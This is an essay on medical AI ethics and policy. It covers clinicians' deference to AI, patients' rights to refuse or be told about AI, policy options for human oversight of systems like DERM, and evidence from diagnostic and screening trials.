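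Nickel's account is more useful for the questions he thinks a clinician should ask before she hands over any discretion: exactly which question the system will answer, whether there are good reasons to let it, whether she knows those reasons, and whether anyone has set limits to its authority. He warns, for instance, that managers might take a system meant to support clinicians and use it to compare their performance without telling them.

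But Hatherley's main concern was with patients, and Nickel's account does less to answer it. A clinician who defers to AI hands over discretion that her patient gave her. Nickel replies that patients' trust in AI will for some time depend on their trust in doctors, and that doctors will still be needed to manage care and do research. That may reassure Brendan that Dr Smith will still have a role, but it doesn't settle whether she should ask him before she lets a system decide.

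Hatherley also limits his argument to trust between individuals. De Proost and Pozzi (2024), in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, focus instead on institutions. This seems sensible, since a hospital usually chooses the system, and a patient can trust or distrust a hospital whatever she thinks of its software.

### Refusing and contesting

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defend a right to withdraw from AI-assisted care, and Bjerring and Busch cite their work on it. This right would let Brendan say no. Hatherley explains that it has a weak and a strong version. The weak version allows patients to refuse diagnosis or treatment planning done entirely by an AI system. The strong version allows them to refuse any diagnosis or treatment planning that involves AI, including decision support.

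Ploug and Holm base the strong version on a right to act on rational concerns about the future. A patient doesn't have to show that the system would harm him. He may fear that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis, or that AI will come to control important institutions. That fear is enough if it is consistent with the science and a group of informed people would find it reasonable.

Hatherley thinks this argument would also justify a right to opt out of managed care, in which insurers control costs partly by limiting treatment. People have had rational concerns about managed care for decades, yet patients have no such right. The strong right would also become expensive as developers build machine learning into X-ray, MRI and ECG machines, because hospitals would have to maintain a second set without it. Ploug and Holm suggest that patients could then demand less AI instead of none, but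 Hatherley replies that this change weakens the reason for having the right.

He is probably right about the strong version. It would be odd if a patient's worries about monopoly could oblige a hospital to keep an inferior scanner. The weak version is easier to accept, but it doesn't help patients whose doctor uses decision support. They can still refuse any treatment she recommends.

A hospital has to do less for a patient who contests an AI's verdict than for one who refuses AI. Mary might say that the system has her family history wrong, or ask for a second doctor's opinion on her 92%. Holm and Ploug think any patient who wants to contest a verdict should be able to, just as a mechanic should respond properly to a customer who politely questions the diagnosis. Contesting also makes diagnoses more accurate if the patient knows something that nobody entered into the system. Patients need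 to know that AI is being used before they can contest its verdict or refuse it.

### Whether to tell the patient

Hatherley has argued both for and against requiring doctors to tell patients when they use machine learning. In his thesis, he argued that they must. He imagined a patient with a debilitating illness who agrees to a long and painful treatment, then discovers that the specialist chose it because a machine-learning system recommended it. Hatherley argued that without disclosure, the patient's consent isn't properly informed, and the patient can't weigh the risks to his safety and privacy or exercise Ploug and Holm's right to refuse.

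A year later he rejected this duty for decision support in general. In the 2024 article, Hatherley takes the arguments for it one at a time:

- **Risk.** AI systems can be biased or fail in new settings. Hatherley replies that if a system is too risky to use without a warning, the hospital shouldn't be using it, and that nobody expects doctors to disclose their own biases.
- **Rights.** Patients can't refuse AI unless they know about it. But this argument needs the strong right to refuse, which he rejects.
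- **Materiality.** Doctors must disclose whatever is material to a patient's decision, and many patients might decide differently if they knew about the AI. Hatherley replies that in a homophobic society, many might also decide differently if they knew that their doctor was gay, and that creates no duty to tell them.
- **Autonomy.** A system may have values built in, or its reasons may be opaque. Disclosing its use wouldn't cure either problem, since the doctor would still have to say that the AI told her so.

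He also fears that hospitals would use disclosure to protect themselves. A hospital could install a poor system, have its doctors mention it to every patient, and then claim that the patients had accepted the risk.

*Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, 2025) strengthens the case for disclosure by citing surveys in which 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified about its use in their care. Hatherley had objected that people's known aversion to algorithms might not extend to doctors who use them. The 60% figure suggests that it does, although patients who feel uncomfortable wouldn't necessarily refuse treatment. His example of the gay doctor still shows that a preference, however common, isn't enough to create a duty.

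But some of what patients want to know is plainly relevant. The woman choosing between 30 months and 26 has good reason to ask what the system was designed to maximise. As Hatherley says, it would not help her much to be told only that the doctor used AI. The doctor should also volunteer that the system ranked the treatments by length of life, since this would help her and she is unlikely to think of asking.

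Hatherley's case against disclosure also depends on how the doctor uses the system. He borrows a comparison from the legal scholar Glenn Cohen, who likens AI advice to a half-remembered lecture or the results of a doctor's last 30 patients. Doctors don't tell patients about such influences, so on this argument they needn't tell them about AI either. The comparison works if the doctor weighs the output along with everything else, but not if she has a duty to follow it even when she disagrees, because a half-remembered lecture has no such authority over her. Hatherley would say that the output was then playing too large a part. Anyone who thinks doctors should have that duty will find it much harder to explain why patients needn't know about the AI.

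## How far policy makers should fix the limits: the main positions

Individual doctors could decide whether to tell patients about AI and how far to rely on it, or a government, regulator or hospital could decide for all of them. Bjerring and Busch think policy makers may have reason to set aside the duty to follow a superior system. They mention restricting medicine to transparent systems as one way to protect patient-centred care, but leave open how strict the rules should be. Other writers defend four broad policies, and several defend parts of more than one.

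DERM, a system that analyses skin lesions, is a useful test for all four positions. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* says that NICE, which advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and technologies, has conditionally recommended DERM for a three-year period while researchers gather more evidence. *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, a page by DERM's maker, Skin Analytics, says the system may make clinical decisions about skin cancer without oversight.

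### Leaving reliance to the clinician

A regulator could check that DERM is safe and performs as its maker claims, and leave the rest to dermatologists. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, report that Braun and colleagues want clinicians to decide when to defer to a recommendation. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, similarly leave hospitals to choose which tools to provide and clinicians to choose which of them to use for a particular patient.

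Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept that a doctor who refuses, without good reason, to use a tool proven to reduce errors is failing professionally. But they think her duty is to consult the tool, not to defer to it. They follow the bioethicist Edmund Pellegrino, who held that a doctor must ask what may be wrong, what she could do about it, and what she should do for this particular patient. They think AI can help with the first two questions, but only a person can answer the third.

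The argument for this policy is that only the clinician sees the case. Whoever writes a rule for DERM can't know that a particular patient will have a lesion in the middle of a tattoo, or that she would rather live with some risk than have another operation on her face.

A doctor can't tell how good the system is just by seeing the case, though, and she may be free to disagree with it only in theory. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe NarxCare, which scores US patients' risk of opioid misuse. Its workings are partly secret, but a patient's score apparently depends in part on how far she has travelled to a doctor or pharmacy, which counts against people in rural areas. NarxCare is officially decision support, but a doctor who prescribes opioids to a patient with a high score risks legal action and even losing her licence, so it is safer for her to refuse. One hospital discharged a woman with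 endometriosis after she received a high score, which turned out to include her pet's medication.

A policy of leaving reliance to clinicians has to protect them when they disagree with the system. Omeljančiuk and colleagues want hospitals to prohibit "forced automation". For example, they object to software that lets a radiologist accept a finding without explanation but makes her justify rejecting one. Their objection also counts against asking doctors to name a new finding before they override a system, because that would discourage overrides based on hunches. A hospital could reduce the imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances.

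### Leaving it to a public or professional body

A doctor can learn very little about a system's error rate from her own experience. Suppose a GP sees one melanoma a year and uses a classifier for ten years. If the classifier misses 5% of melanomas, there is a 60% chance that it will miss none of her ten cases. If it misses 10%, that chance is still 35%. A national register that followed 2,000 melanomas would record about 100 misses at the lower rate and 200 at the higher, a difference that is easy to detect.

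This is the main reason for letting a public or professional body decide which systems merit reliance, and for which patients. Starke and Ienca similarly argue in *Misplaced Trust and Distrust* that patients who can't assess a system themselves can go by a regulator's approval. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, reports a proposal by the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician-scientist Eric Topol. They want clinical certification for AI in addition to the Food and Drug Administration's safety checks, perhaps from independent bodies that understand how hospitals work.

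Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, proposes a stricter procedure for algorithms in courts, policing and welfare. An agency would have to publish a report giving its reasons for using an algorithm and evidence that staff can oversee it as the agency intends. The public would have to review and approve the report before the agency could start using the algorithm.

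The algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. In medicine, a rigorously tested classifier could presumably decide largely or entirely by itself whether a lesion is malignant, because that is a matter of prediction. Deciding whether to operate on a frail 90-year-old takes discretion, so people should normally make that decision, with help from an algorithm only if research shows that it improves their choices.

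A national body knows more than any doctor about groups of patients, but nothing about the individual patient a doctor is treating. Its mistakes also affect more people, because a wrong approval can harm patients in every clinic that follows it, while a GP who wrongly relies on a classifier harms only her own patients.

### Fixed limits and meaningful human control

Some limits would apply however accurate a system became. A government might require a clinician to sign off every AI verdict, allow only interpretable models of the kind Rudin recommends, or exclude AI from certain decisions. Green supports exclusions outside medicine, arguing that police facial recognition would violate people's rights even if it were more accurate. The patient's right to refuse AI, which Ploug and Holm propose, would be another fixed limit. Omeljančiuk and colleagues, who otherwise favour strong human control,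 reject this right because they think doctors should choose their own diagnostic tools.

The case for sign-off starts from a worry about responsibility. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where an AI system's decision wrongs someone and no person meets the conditions for being responsible. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio point out that the problem goes beyond finding someone to blame, because a doctor who has lost control of a decision may be unable to justify it to her patient or to live up to her own professional standards.

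Their remedy is meaningful human control, as Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven defined it in 2018. The first condition, tracking, requires the arrangement of software, staff and rules to respond to the reasons of the people who matter to the decision. If a patient explains that her mole looks odd because she burned it last week, the outcome must be able to change. The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved to understand what the system can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. A dermatologist who signs off the system's verdicts without knowing that nobody tested it on lesions under fingernails wouldn't meet the tracing condition.

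An override button is therefore not enough for meaningful control. NarxCare leaves the prescription to the doctor, but Pozzi and Santoni de Sio think it fails the tracking condition. A patient may have a good reason for her long trip to the pharmacy, but that reason doesn't change her score, and a doctor who is afraid of losing their licence may not act on it either.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues base their argument for control on the nature of responsibility. Only a moral agent can be responsible, and a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and take responsibility for what it does. AI systems do none of these things, so a doctor can't transfer her responsibility to them. She must therefore be free to reject their advice, because it makes no sense to hold her accountable for a recommendation she couldn't decline.

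At most, this shows that some person must answer for each decision, not that it must be the doctor at the bedside. When a lift with no attendant falls, people can still hold the manufacturer and the building's owner responsible. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio agree that developers, managers, doctors and patients can share control, but they insist that physicians have some of it, because a distant lawmaker can't account for what happened between a doctor and her patient. This is persuasive for opioid prescriptions, where a lot depends on what the patient says, but less so for reading scans, where they accept that the patient's testimony may matter less.

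### Green's case against sign-off

Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of public-sector algorithms, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, some emphasise that staff may depart from its advice, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that they all assume an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack.

An agency can get round a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Giving people real discretion doesn't help much either, because they follow bad advice and reject good advice. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people. Explanations can even make people more trusting of wrong advice.

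Green traces the problem to the task itself, because an agency adopts an algorithm that predicts better than its staff and then asks the same staff to catch the algorithm's mistakes. Catching mistakes is even harder when they are rare. If a dermatologist signs off 200 verdicts a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, she has to find one error a week among 999 correct verdicts.

A clinician who misses an AI system's error may well get the blame. Police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, and the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green thinks the companies and the chief were more responsible, because they had introduced a poorly tested technology known to be less accurate on Black faces. On this view, a rule requiring a person to sign off on a system's output lets the people who chose a bad system shift the blame to the people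 who have to use it.

Much of this evidence comes from courts, policing and laboratory experiments, and a doctor, unlike a judge, can order a biopsy to find out. Green also thinks better design might help, for instance by having people record their own judgement before they see the algorithm's. Still, the criticism is serious for any rule that relies on sign-off to catch errors, though less so for a rule that keeps a doctor involved so that patients have someone who will listen to them.

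### Letting the system work alone

If people are bad at checking a system, their checks may lead to deaths. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) reports the argument that where AI consistently outperforms human judgement, a human reviewer adds only noise.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 lesions are melanomas, and that an AI system working alone finds 95 of them. A dermatologist then reviews every result and makes the final decision. She catches 2 of the 5 melanomas the system missed, but wrongly dismisses 8 of the 95 it found. Together they miss 11, so six more patients go without an early diagnosis than if the system had worked alone.

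The hospital could let her add alarms but not cancel them, and then only three melanomas would go undetected. But she may also have been cancelling false alarms. If she cancelled 600 of them, letting the system work alone would find six more melanomas but lead to 600 more biopsies. That might be worth it, and if it clearly is, the hospital will struggle to justify keeping her veto. Permission to rely on the system without review would then become almost a requirement.

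Review can also do harm, because the time dermatologists spend confirming that moles are harmless keeps other patients waiting. In its comments on a draft of the guidance, published in NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, Skin Analytics put urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer at more than 680,000 in 2023, rising by 11% a year, and cited a backlog of 441,000 non-urgent appointments. The company has an obvious interest in these figures, but NICE's committee agreed that there was an unmet need.

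Rajpurkar and Topol favour a limited form of this policy. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that radiologists with AI assistance sometimes defer to it too much and sometimes discount valid findings. He and Topol therefore propose dividing the work between radiologists and AI. AI might assemble a patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan, or write the report afterwards. A hospital could also let AI clear the normal scans by itself and have radiologists read only the abnormal ones.

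Rajpurkar says that on current evidence, neither complete automation nor fully integrated assistance is best, and wants hospitals to run pilot programmes and publish the results. Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospital system, sees more room for automation now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk -- it moves it to patients* quotes him as saying, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." The article is an opinion piece from an AI vendor, which disagrees with him on the grounds that AI doesn't yet replicate a radiologist's judgement.

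*The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026) warns that a system working without review can repeat an error at scale, and that its performance can change from one site to another. One compromise, suggested by *Balancing Innovation and Control* (2025), is to match the amount of oversight to the harm that an error could do. This assumes that oversight reduces harm. If the dermatologist's review causes more melanomas to be missed than it catches, the seriousness of melanoma is a reason to drop the review.

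### One lesion system under four policies

The table applies the simplest form of each policy to DERM. The people listed as answering for an error are those who would be morally responsible, whatever a court might decide.

| Policy | What DERM could do | Who answers for a missed melanoma | What would trigger withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians decide | Advise any dermatologist who wants its opinion | The dermatologist, or the maker if the product is defective | The regulator finds that it performs worse than its maker claims |
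| An expert body decides | Guide care for the patients and clinics that the body has approved | The body and the hospital, or a dermatologist who goes beyond the approval | Errors in an approved group exceed a set limit |
| Fixed limits | Advise, while a dermatologist decides every case | The dermatologist, or the hospital if she had no real chance to disagree | Dermatologists lose real control, even if results are good |
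| The system works alone where it does better | Discharge or refer patients without review | The maker and the hospital | Human review starts to produce better results |

Under a policy of fixed limits, a hospital whose dermatologists approved everything DERM proposed would have to restore the dermatologists' real control or stop using DERM. It would have to do so even if fewer patients were dying than before and the change would lead to more deaths. Supporters could reply that medicine often puts rights before results, as when a doctor respects a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment. But that patient has chosen the risk, and few patients would choose a worse diagnosis so that a dermatologist could keep control.

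In practice, the NHS combines approval by an expert body with letting the system work alone. Daly, the chief executive of Skin Analytics, explains in *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS* that hospitals may use DERM autonomously, but that NICE recommends a dermatologist's review for patients with Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI, the two darkest of six categories. An individual doctor could hardly work out this limit for herself, since she would need results for many patients with dark skin.

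If DERM works alone and misses a patient's melanoma, she has no doctor to ask about it, because no doctor examined the image. The maker and the hospital can close that responsibility gap only if they accept responsibility before anything goes wrong. Otherwise each could blame the other, and the patient would be worse off than under a rule requiring a doctor to sign off, which would at least tell her who that doctor was.

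### Rules that trust too much or too little

Starke and Ienca classify trust in medical AI by asking whether the system is trustworthy, whether the user trusts it, and whether the user has good reasons for that attitude. They approve only two of the eight possible combinations: trusting a trustworthy system for good reasons, and distrusting an untrustworthy one for good reasons. Someone who trusts an excellent system merely because it's convenient gets a good result, but the same habit will lead her to trust a bad system.

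They have individuals in mind, but policy makers can make the same mistakes when they set rules. Letting DERM discharge patients is misplaced trust on a national scale if it is unreliable, and keeping it out of clinics is misplaced distrust if it is reliable. In August 2024, NICE's draft *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024) called for more research before the NHS could use DERM. NICE issued the conditional recommendation in May 2025 and left it unchanged after a review in March 2026. Some patients lost out during the nine months between the draft and the recommendation if DERM is as good as its maker believes, and others have been at risk since the recommendation if it isn't.

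The harm from trusting AI too much is easier to see than the harm from trusting it too little. A patient whom DERM wrongly discharges may end up in the newspapers, but nobody can name the patients whose cancers spread while a regulator waited for better evidence. Policy makers therefore have a reason to err towards distrust that has nothing to do with patients' interests. Human reviewers can make both mistakes, by approving a wrong verdict or overruling a correct one, so requiring their sign-off is a less safe compromise than it can look.

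Starke and Ienca also describe people who judge a system too heavily by a single case. A user might trust a poor system because one recommendation matched the guidelines, or reject a good one because it once gave dangerous advice. A health service would make the second mistake if it withdrew DERM after one notorious death without asking how many melanomas dermatologists miss. One death can still justify a pause if it exposes a fault that affects other patients, such as software that mixes up patients' photographs.

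Policy makers might be able to set finer rules for a system that shows its limits. Starke, Drogt and Jongsma argue in *Computer Says* that medical AI should signal when it is uncertain and when a recommendation depends on something it lacks, such as the patient's own experience. They warn that systematically dismissing AI can harm patients, just as relying on it too much can. If the signals proved reliable, a hospital could require a dermatologist's review only in cases where DERM gave such a signal.

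### The facts on which the policies depend

Part of this disagreement is about values. Evidence that a system finds more melanomas won't persuade someone who believes every patient has a right to a human decision. But most of the arguments depend on facts, beginning with how accurate a system is in the clinics that use it. If DERM does as well in a busy hospital as it did in its tests, there is a strong case for letting it work alone. If its performance varies from place to place, somebody has to decide where to use it, and a national approval may be too broad.

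The case for each policy also depends on how well clinicians can tell good advice from bad. Leaving reliance to their judgement, or requiring their signature as a safeguard, makes sense only if they can. If they can't, policy makers have to choose between letting an expert body set the terms of reliance and letting the system work alone. Clinicians' ability might vary with the kind of case. For instance, they might notice that a photograph is blurred but not that a system does badly on scalp lesions.

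Finally, someone has to be able to detect failures, which is hardest when a system clears patients by itself. A biopsy reveals a false alarm, but a patient with a missed melanoma goes home reassured. Suppose that 10,000 cleared lesions include 5 melanomas, and a dermatologist rechecks 200 lesions at random. Her sample has only about a one in ten chance of including any of the melanomas, and she would still have to recognise it. A hospital that linked its records to a cancer register would eventually find most of the missed melanomas, though perhaps too late for some patients.

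## Whether AI systems are more accurate in the clinics that use them

The duty that Bjerring and Busch describe applies to a doctor only if the AI system is better than she is. Doctors and hospitals mostly have to judge this from published studies, some kinds of which reveal far more about real clinics than others. The table lists the main kinds, from the weakest evidence about patients to the strongest.

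| Kind of study | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases | Whether a system reasons well from facts that someone else has gathered | Whether it would do well with a patient whose facts nobody has gathered yet |
| Stored scans and records | Whether the system or the doctor makes fewer mistakes on that material | How each would do at work |
| Use on new patients | Whether the system's accuracy holds up in an ordinary clinic | What would have happened without it |
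| Randomised trials with patient outcomes | Whether using the system changes what happens to patients | Who was right when the doctor and the system disagreed |

A randomised trial usually compares clinicians who have the system with clinicians who don't. Such a trial can give a hospital good reason to install the system without showing that a doctor should prefer its conclusion to her own. Tests on written cases and stored scans do compare the system directly with doctors, but under artificial conditions.

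### Written cases and stored scans

*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes an AI system that read old mammograms (breast X-rays) by itself and outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. It also cites a review of 16 studies that measured performance by AUC, the chance that a reader gives a random patient with cancer a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. When radiologists read the mammograms as a test, AI systems had an AUC of 0.87 and the radiologists 0.81. But when AI was compared with radiologists' original readings of consecutive women at screening, the two did about equally well.

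Part of the systems' lead therefore probably comes from the test conditions. Test sets usually contain far more cancers than a screening clinic sees, and radiologists may read differently when they know their answers can't harm anyone. Kerasidou and Kerasidou cite Drogt and colleagues, among others, for the view that claims of AI outperforming clinicians are overstated, and the mammography results give that view some support.

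Written cases make larger comparisons possible. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, summarises a Max Planck study of more than 40,000 diagnoses on 2,100 realistic cases. Collectives of AI models were more accurate than 85% of the doctors. Groups that combined doctors and AI did better than either alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes. The mixed groups would have lost this advantage if the doctors had simply adopted the models' answers, which is a difficulty for a duty to defer to AI.

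Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) came closer to practice in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* by using the records of 79 patients from a Boston emergency department. They gave the same notes to o1, a language model from OpenAI, and to two experienced doctors. Two other doctors scored the diagnoses and mostly couldn't tell which came from the AI. The table gives the share of patients for whom o1 and each experienced doctor got the diagnosis exactly or very nearly right.

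| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 66% | 54% | 48% |
| First assessment by an emergency doctor | 70% | 61% | 51% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 80% | 76% | 68% |

The journal *Science* published a later version in April 2026, which included 76 patients, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Shah (2026) reports in *OpenAI o1 model outperforms human doctors in ER diagnoses* that o1 scored 67% in early emergency cases, compared with roughly 50% to 55% for physicians. In the 2024 version, o1's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. It was right about nine more patients than the better doctor at that stage, but only three more by admission, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

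*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* objects that text-only comparisons force doctors to compete on the AI's "home turf", and calls conclusions drawn from them scientifically invalid. That criticism is too strong for the emergency study, since doctors do sometimes give a second opinion from the notes alone. But the result is much weaker evidence about the doctor on duty, who can see that the patient is grey and sweating. Brodeur and colleagues themselves point out that emergency doctors often have to decide how urgent a case is and where to send the patient, which is a different task from diagnosis. One of them, Adam Rodman, thought the model probably wouldn't do as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

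The same researchers tested an earlier version of o1 on written teaching cases. It got a perfect score for presenting its reasoning in 78 of 80 attempts, while attending physicians (fully qualified hospital doctors) did so in 28 of 80. But it didn't identify significantly more of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss than the physicians did.

A comparison also needs a reliable way to establish the correct diagnosis. Bektaş Aksoy, Günaydın and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic*, gave three language models the clinical details and chest X-rays of consecutive patients. They counted a diagnosis as correct if at least two of three lung specialists agreed on it. This is a sensible way to measure how closely a model matches specialists, but it can't show that a model is better than they are, because a model that recognised a disease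 all three had missed would be marked wrong.

### New patients in ordinary clinics

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults described their symptoms in a text chat with AMIE, an experimental medical language model from Google, up to five days before an urgent-care visit in Boston. The final diagnosis, taken from the patient's chart eight weeks later, was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and among its top three in 75%.

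Clinicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses about as highly as those of the primary care doctors and nurse practitioners who saw the patients. They judged AMIE's treatment plans similarly safe and appropriate, but less practical and less cost-effective. The comparison is hard to interpret because AMIE couldn't examine anyone, while the doctors and nurse practitioners received its transcript and list before the visit. Some of their good diagnoses may therefore have come from AMIE. Finding no significant difference in 100 patients also doesn't show that the two are equally good.

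Studies of AI in breast screening are much larger. In Germany, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, known as PRAIM, covered 463,094 women. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women for further tests. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

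Neither country assigned women to AI at random. The women whose mammograms went through the AI system may have differed from the others, or the radiologists who used it may have been better or more attentive. The results are impressive, but only a randomised trial can separate the effect of the AI from differences like these.

### Randomised trials in screening

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI. The AI system gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10. The system also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

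The table combines the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and others, 2026) with the detection figures from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
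| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening didn't detect and that were found before the next round or within two years. The trial mainly tested whether AI made them more than 20% more common. They were 12% less common with AI, with a plausible range from 35% less common to 18% more common, so AI passed the test. Because that range includes an increase, the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer, a cancer news site, announced a 12% reduction. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly described the fall as non-significant.

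The gain in sensitivity is statistically firmer but harder to interpret, because sensitivity rises whenever a programme finds more cancers, even if some of them would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, that is 6.4 out of 7.95 per 1,000 women, or 80.5%. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but was followed by only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so the rest would otherwise have come to light at the next screening or later, if at all.

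The expert panel thinks finding the extra cancers was a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging but doesn't rule out overdiagnosis, and Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. If AI is finding dangerous cancers early, the women screened with it should have fewer cancers left to find at later screenings.

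The MASAI trial gives screening programmes a strong reason to replace the second radiologist with AI for most mammograms, especially as the reading workload fell by 44%. It is weaker support for a radiologist's duty to defer to the AI, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram and the published results don't show how often the AI was right when a radiologist disagreed with it.

There is similar evidence for colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Sánchez describes a trial of software that highlights possible growths, with 685 patients. The software raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Most of the extra adenomas in the first trial were small, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients later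 developed cancer. The doctor gives up very little by following this software, because she can immediately look at the spot it highlights.

### Randomised trials of language models

A language model's advice is harder to check at a glance, and the trials have produced less consistent results. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that used the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient, one of them with help from the language model AMIE. Specialists in these diseases, who didn't know which assessments were assisted, found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. They preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%. The researchers assigned the help at random,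 but the records were old and the assessments didn't affect any patient's treatment.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, tested a language model on its patients. Most of them see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red light. The officer has to read a red alert but doesn't have to follow it.

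*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits, some with the AI tool and some without. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. But when Penda followed up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

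Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later randomised trial, with less striking results, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it.

Those raw figures slightly favour working without AI, but after allowing for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The clinics contributed very unevenly to the two groups, with one supplying 1,088 of the 4,693 patients analysed in the AI group but only 401 of the 4,654 in the other. Even the adjusted result is compatible with no effect. The researchers put the likely range between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients, so a large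 benefit is improbable.

Officers with AI Consult wrote better notes and had 74% higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis. But AI Consult works by checking notes, so it may have improved the notes more than the care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* describes a design that avoids this problem. At two Nigerian clinics, health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after receiving feedback from a language model. On-site physicians, who evaluated and treated the same patients, then assessed both plans without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests for common conditions provided a further check.

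A short trial can also miss real benefits. Njeri, who works at Penda, told Michigan Public (2026) that without AI Consult she would have sent home a child who turned out to need a specialist and may need surgery. If she had, the child might have seemed no worse two weeks later. Deaths and hospital admissions would be more convincing measures, but they are so rare in primary care that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference.

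The Penda trial's most direct assessment of the advice itself was an expert review of 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. This is good evidence that a clinical officer should take a red alert seriously. The review doesn't show what the system failed to flag, and many alerts may have concerned gaps in the notes rather than a disputed diagnosis.

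### The same system in another clinic

As with the skin lesions, a smaller share of a system's alarms is correct where a disease is rarer, so moving a system to another clinic can change how often its alarms are correct. Suppose a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is moved from a hospital clinic, where 10% of patients have a disease, to a general practice, where 1% do. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients in each place.

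| | Hospital clinic | General practice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 50% | 8% |
| Missed patients among those cleared | 10 of 820 (1.2%) | 1 of 892 (0.1%) |

If the software still reports a 50% chance of disease for a flagged patient, it overstates the risk sixfold. A GP who knows how common the disease is among her patients can correct the figure, whereas one who defers to it will alarm many healthy people. The system's negative results, however, have become more reliable.

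Sensitivity and specificity also tend to change between hospitals and general practice. Patients who reach a hospital often have more advanced disease, which is easier to recognise. If the system found only 7 of the 10 sick patients in general practice, it would miss 3 instead of the 1 expected from the hospital's figures.

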